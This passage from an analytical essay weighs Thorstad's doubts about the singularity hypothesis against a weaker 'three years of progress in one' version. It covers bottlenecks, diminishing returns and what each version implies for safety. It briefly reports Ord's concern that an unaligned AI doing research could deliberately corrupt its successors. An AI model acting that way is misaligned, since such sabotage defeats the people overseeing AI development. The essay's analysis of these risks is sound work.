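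"A great deal in a short time" is too vague to test. Davidson and Houlden's standard of three years of progress in one year is a usable substitute, and the table applies Thorstad's five reasons for doubt to that standard.

| Thorstad's reason | Against the strong version | Against three years in one |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | Strong, because long accelerating runs are rare | Weaker, because the claim is much smaller |
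| Ideas become harder to find | Strong if r falls below 1 early | Limited, because a large initial speed-up can offset it |
| Bottlenecks | Strong | Strong, because they can limit the initial speed-up |
| Physical limits | Strong if they are close | Weak, unless software is already near its limit |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power | Strong against growth by orders of magnitude | Weak, because the standard is past progress |

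Bottlenecks do the most damage to the weak version. If AI research had the same elasticity of substitution as US manufacturing (a ρ of about −0.4), and labour and computing power had equal weight, unlimited labour could raise research effort at most 5.7-fold. Software would then not reach the sixfold speed-up needed for three years of progress in one, whatever the value of r. A defender of the weak version must therefore show that AI researchers can make good use of a fixed supply of computing power.

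The objection that ideas get harder to find loses much of its force because the weak version can be true even when r is below 1. With r fixed at 0.7 and p at 0.3, a 32-fold initial speed-up still produces about 3.6 years of progress in the first year, although each doubling takes longer than the last. An eightfold speed-up produces only 1.9 years, so the objection still matters for moderate speed-ups.

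Thorstad's point about computing power mostly stops applying because a year of progress already reflects how much intelligence people gained from ten times as much effective compute, even if the gain was small. His point would matter again if future increases in effective compute improved ability less than past ones did. Davidson and Houlden assume this won't happen, but acknowledge that the assumption may be too optimistic if developers must use a lot of computing power to generate high-quality data.

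### The sizes at stake

The disputed claims also differ in how intelligent AI must become. Chalmers's conclusion concerns AI that is as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice, or that reaches some multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Thorstad disputes the prediction that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than its creators.

Davidson and Houlden's three years of progress correspond to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and ten years to a ten-billionfold increase. These numbers are larger than Chalmers's, but effective compute measures a model's inputs, not its intelligence. ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came about three years after ChatGPT. Each was a big change, but few people would call ChatGPT a thousand times as intelligent as GPT-2, or o3 a thousand times as intelligent as ChatGPT.

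Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's guess about a millionfold increase, or six years of progress, to imagine the result. An AI company might start with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. It would end with 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

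That would be an enormous workforce, and its members would be more capable than any human. But three times the gap between a top expert and a median one is much less than the distance from a human to a mouse. If every year of progress added the same amount, the 16 years at the far end of Davidson and Houlden's range would put software eight of those gaps ahead. Nobody has a scale for judging whether eight is enough to meet Chalmers's definition.

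The claims also depend on different parameters. Fitting three years of progress into one depends mainly on the initial speed-up, while a growth rate that keeps rising depends on r staying above 1. Chalmers's conclusion allows decades, so it depends mainly on how much improvement is possible before the returns run out. Evidence that r is above 1 today bears most directly on acceleration and is almost no help in estimating how far away the limits are.

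### Whether the weak version is nearly as worrying

Ord gives a reason to think it might be. If AI research ran ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the growth curve, a decade of progress would take a year. Safety research, companies' deliberations and society's responses might not keep up. Each new model could be so much more capable than the last that people had no chance to learn from the problems of intermediate ones. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in capability, which might encourage a winner-take-all race.

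These dangers don't require acceleration, but they do depend on how large the speed-up is and how long it lasts. In the case where r starts at 0.6 and software progress initially becomes eight times faster, software produces 1.5 years of progress in the first year and less in the second. Developers and governments could probably adapt to that more easily than to ten years of progress in one year, although both might count as "rapid progress" under a loose definition of the weak hypothesis.

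The starting point also matters. Three years of progress took OpenAI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT without an obvious catastrophe. The same amount of progress, starting from AI that matches the best human researchers, could produce systems whose work no person can check. Ord also notes that an unaligned AI doing the research could deliberately corrupt all its successors. That danger would exist even if progress were slow, though people would have less time to notice if it were fast.

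Some dangers depend on how far AI surpasses people. If the fear is that no human institution could resist AI, the difference between a few expert-sized gaps and the gap between a human and a mouse could be decisive. "Nearly as worrisome" is therefore fair for a speed-up of around tenfold that lasts a year or more, but not for every claim that the weak version could include.

### An answer or a change of subject

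Thorstad regards the weak version as a different claim. In the interview, he objected to people using the word "weak" to back away from what they had said. He cited the introduction to a 2012 anthology edited by Eden and colleagues, which defined a singularity hypothesis by a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a fundamental discontinuity in human history. He said everyone had agreed on this definition until very recently.

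That overstates the agreement. The 2020 paper that distinguished weak and strong singularities began by observing that several definitions already existed. More importantly, Chalmers's argument requires superintelligence to follow within decades but doesn't require the growth rate to rise. Dropping acceleration therefore moves the thesis closer to what he argued in 2010, whereas dropping the vast superiority over humans gives up his conclusion that there would be superintelligence.

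Kirk-Giannini and Davidson can reply that the hypothesis attracted attention because of its implications for safety. If a smaller and better-supported claim has nearly the same implications, refuting the larger one gives little reassurance. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. Its abstract calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios "highly improbable" but describes it as credible that self-improvement will bring safety-relevant changes in a short time.

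Thorstad's complaint about definitions does not count against this reply, because a new claim can still be true. But he is right that evidence for the weak version does not establish the strong one. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson seem to accept this, since they defend the strong version separately.

The distinction also matters for conclusions beyond AI safety. In the interview, Thorstad discussed the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is high this century but will fall by several orders of magnitude if humanity survives the century. He said the most popular argument for this drop is that AI will become capable enough to protect humanity from every other danger. Someone who believes only that a few years of progress will be compressed into one has no obvious reason to expect an AI that powerful.
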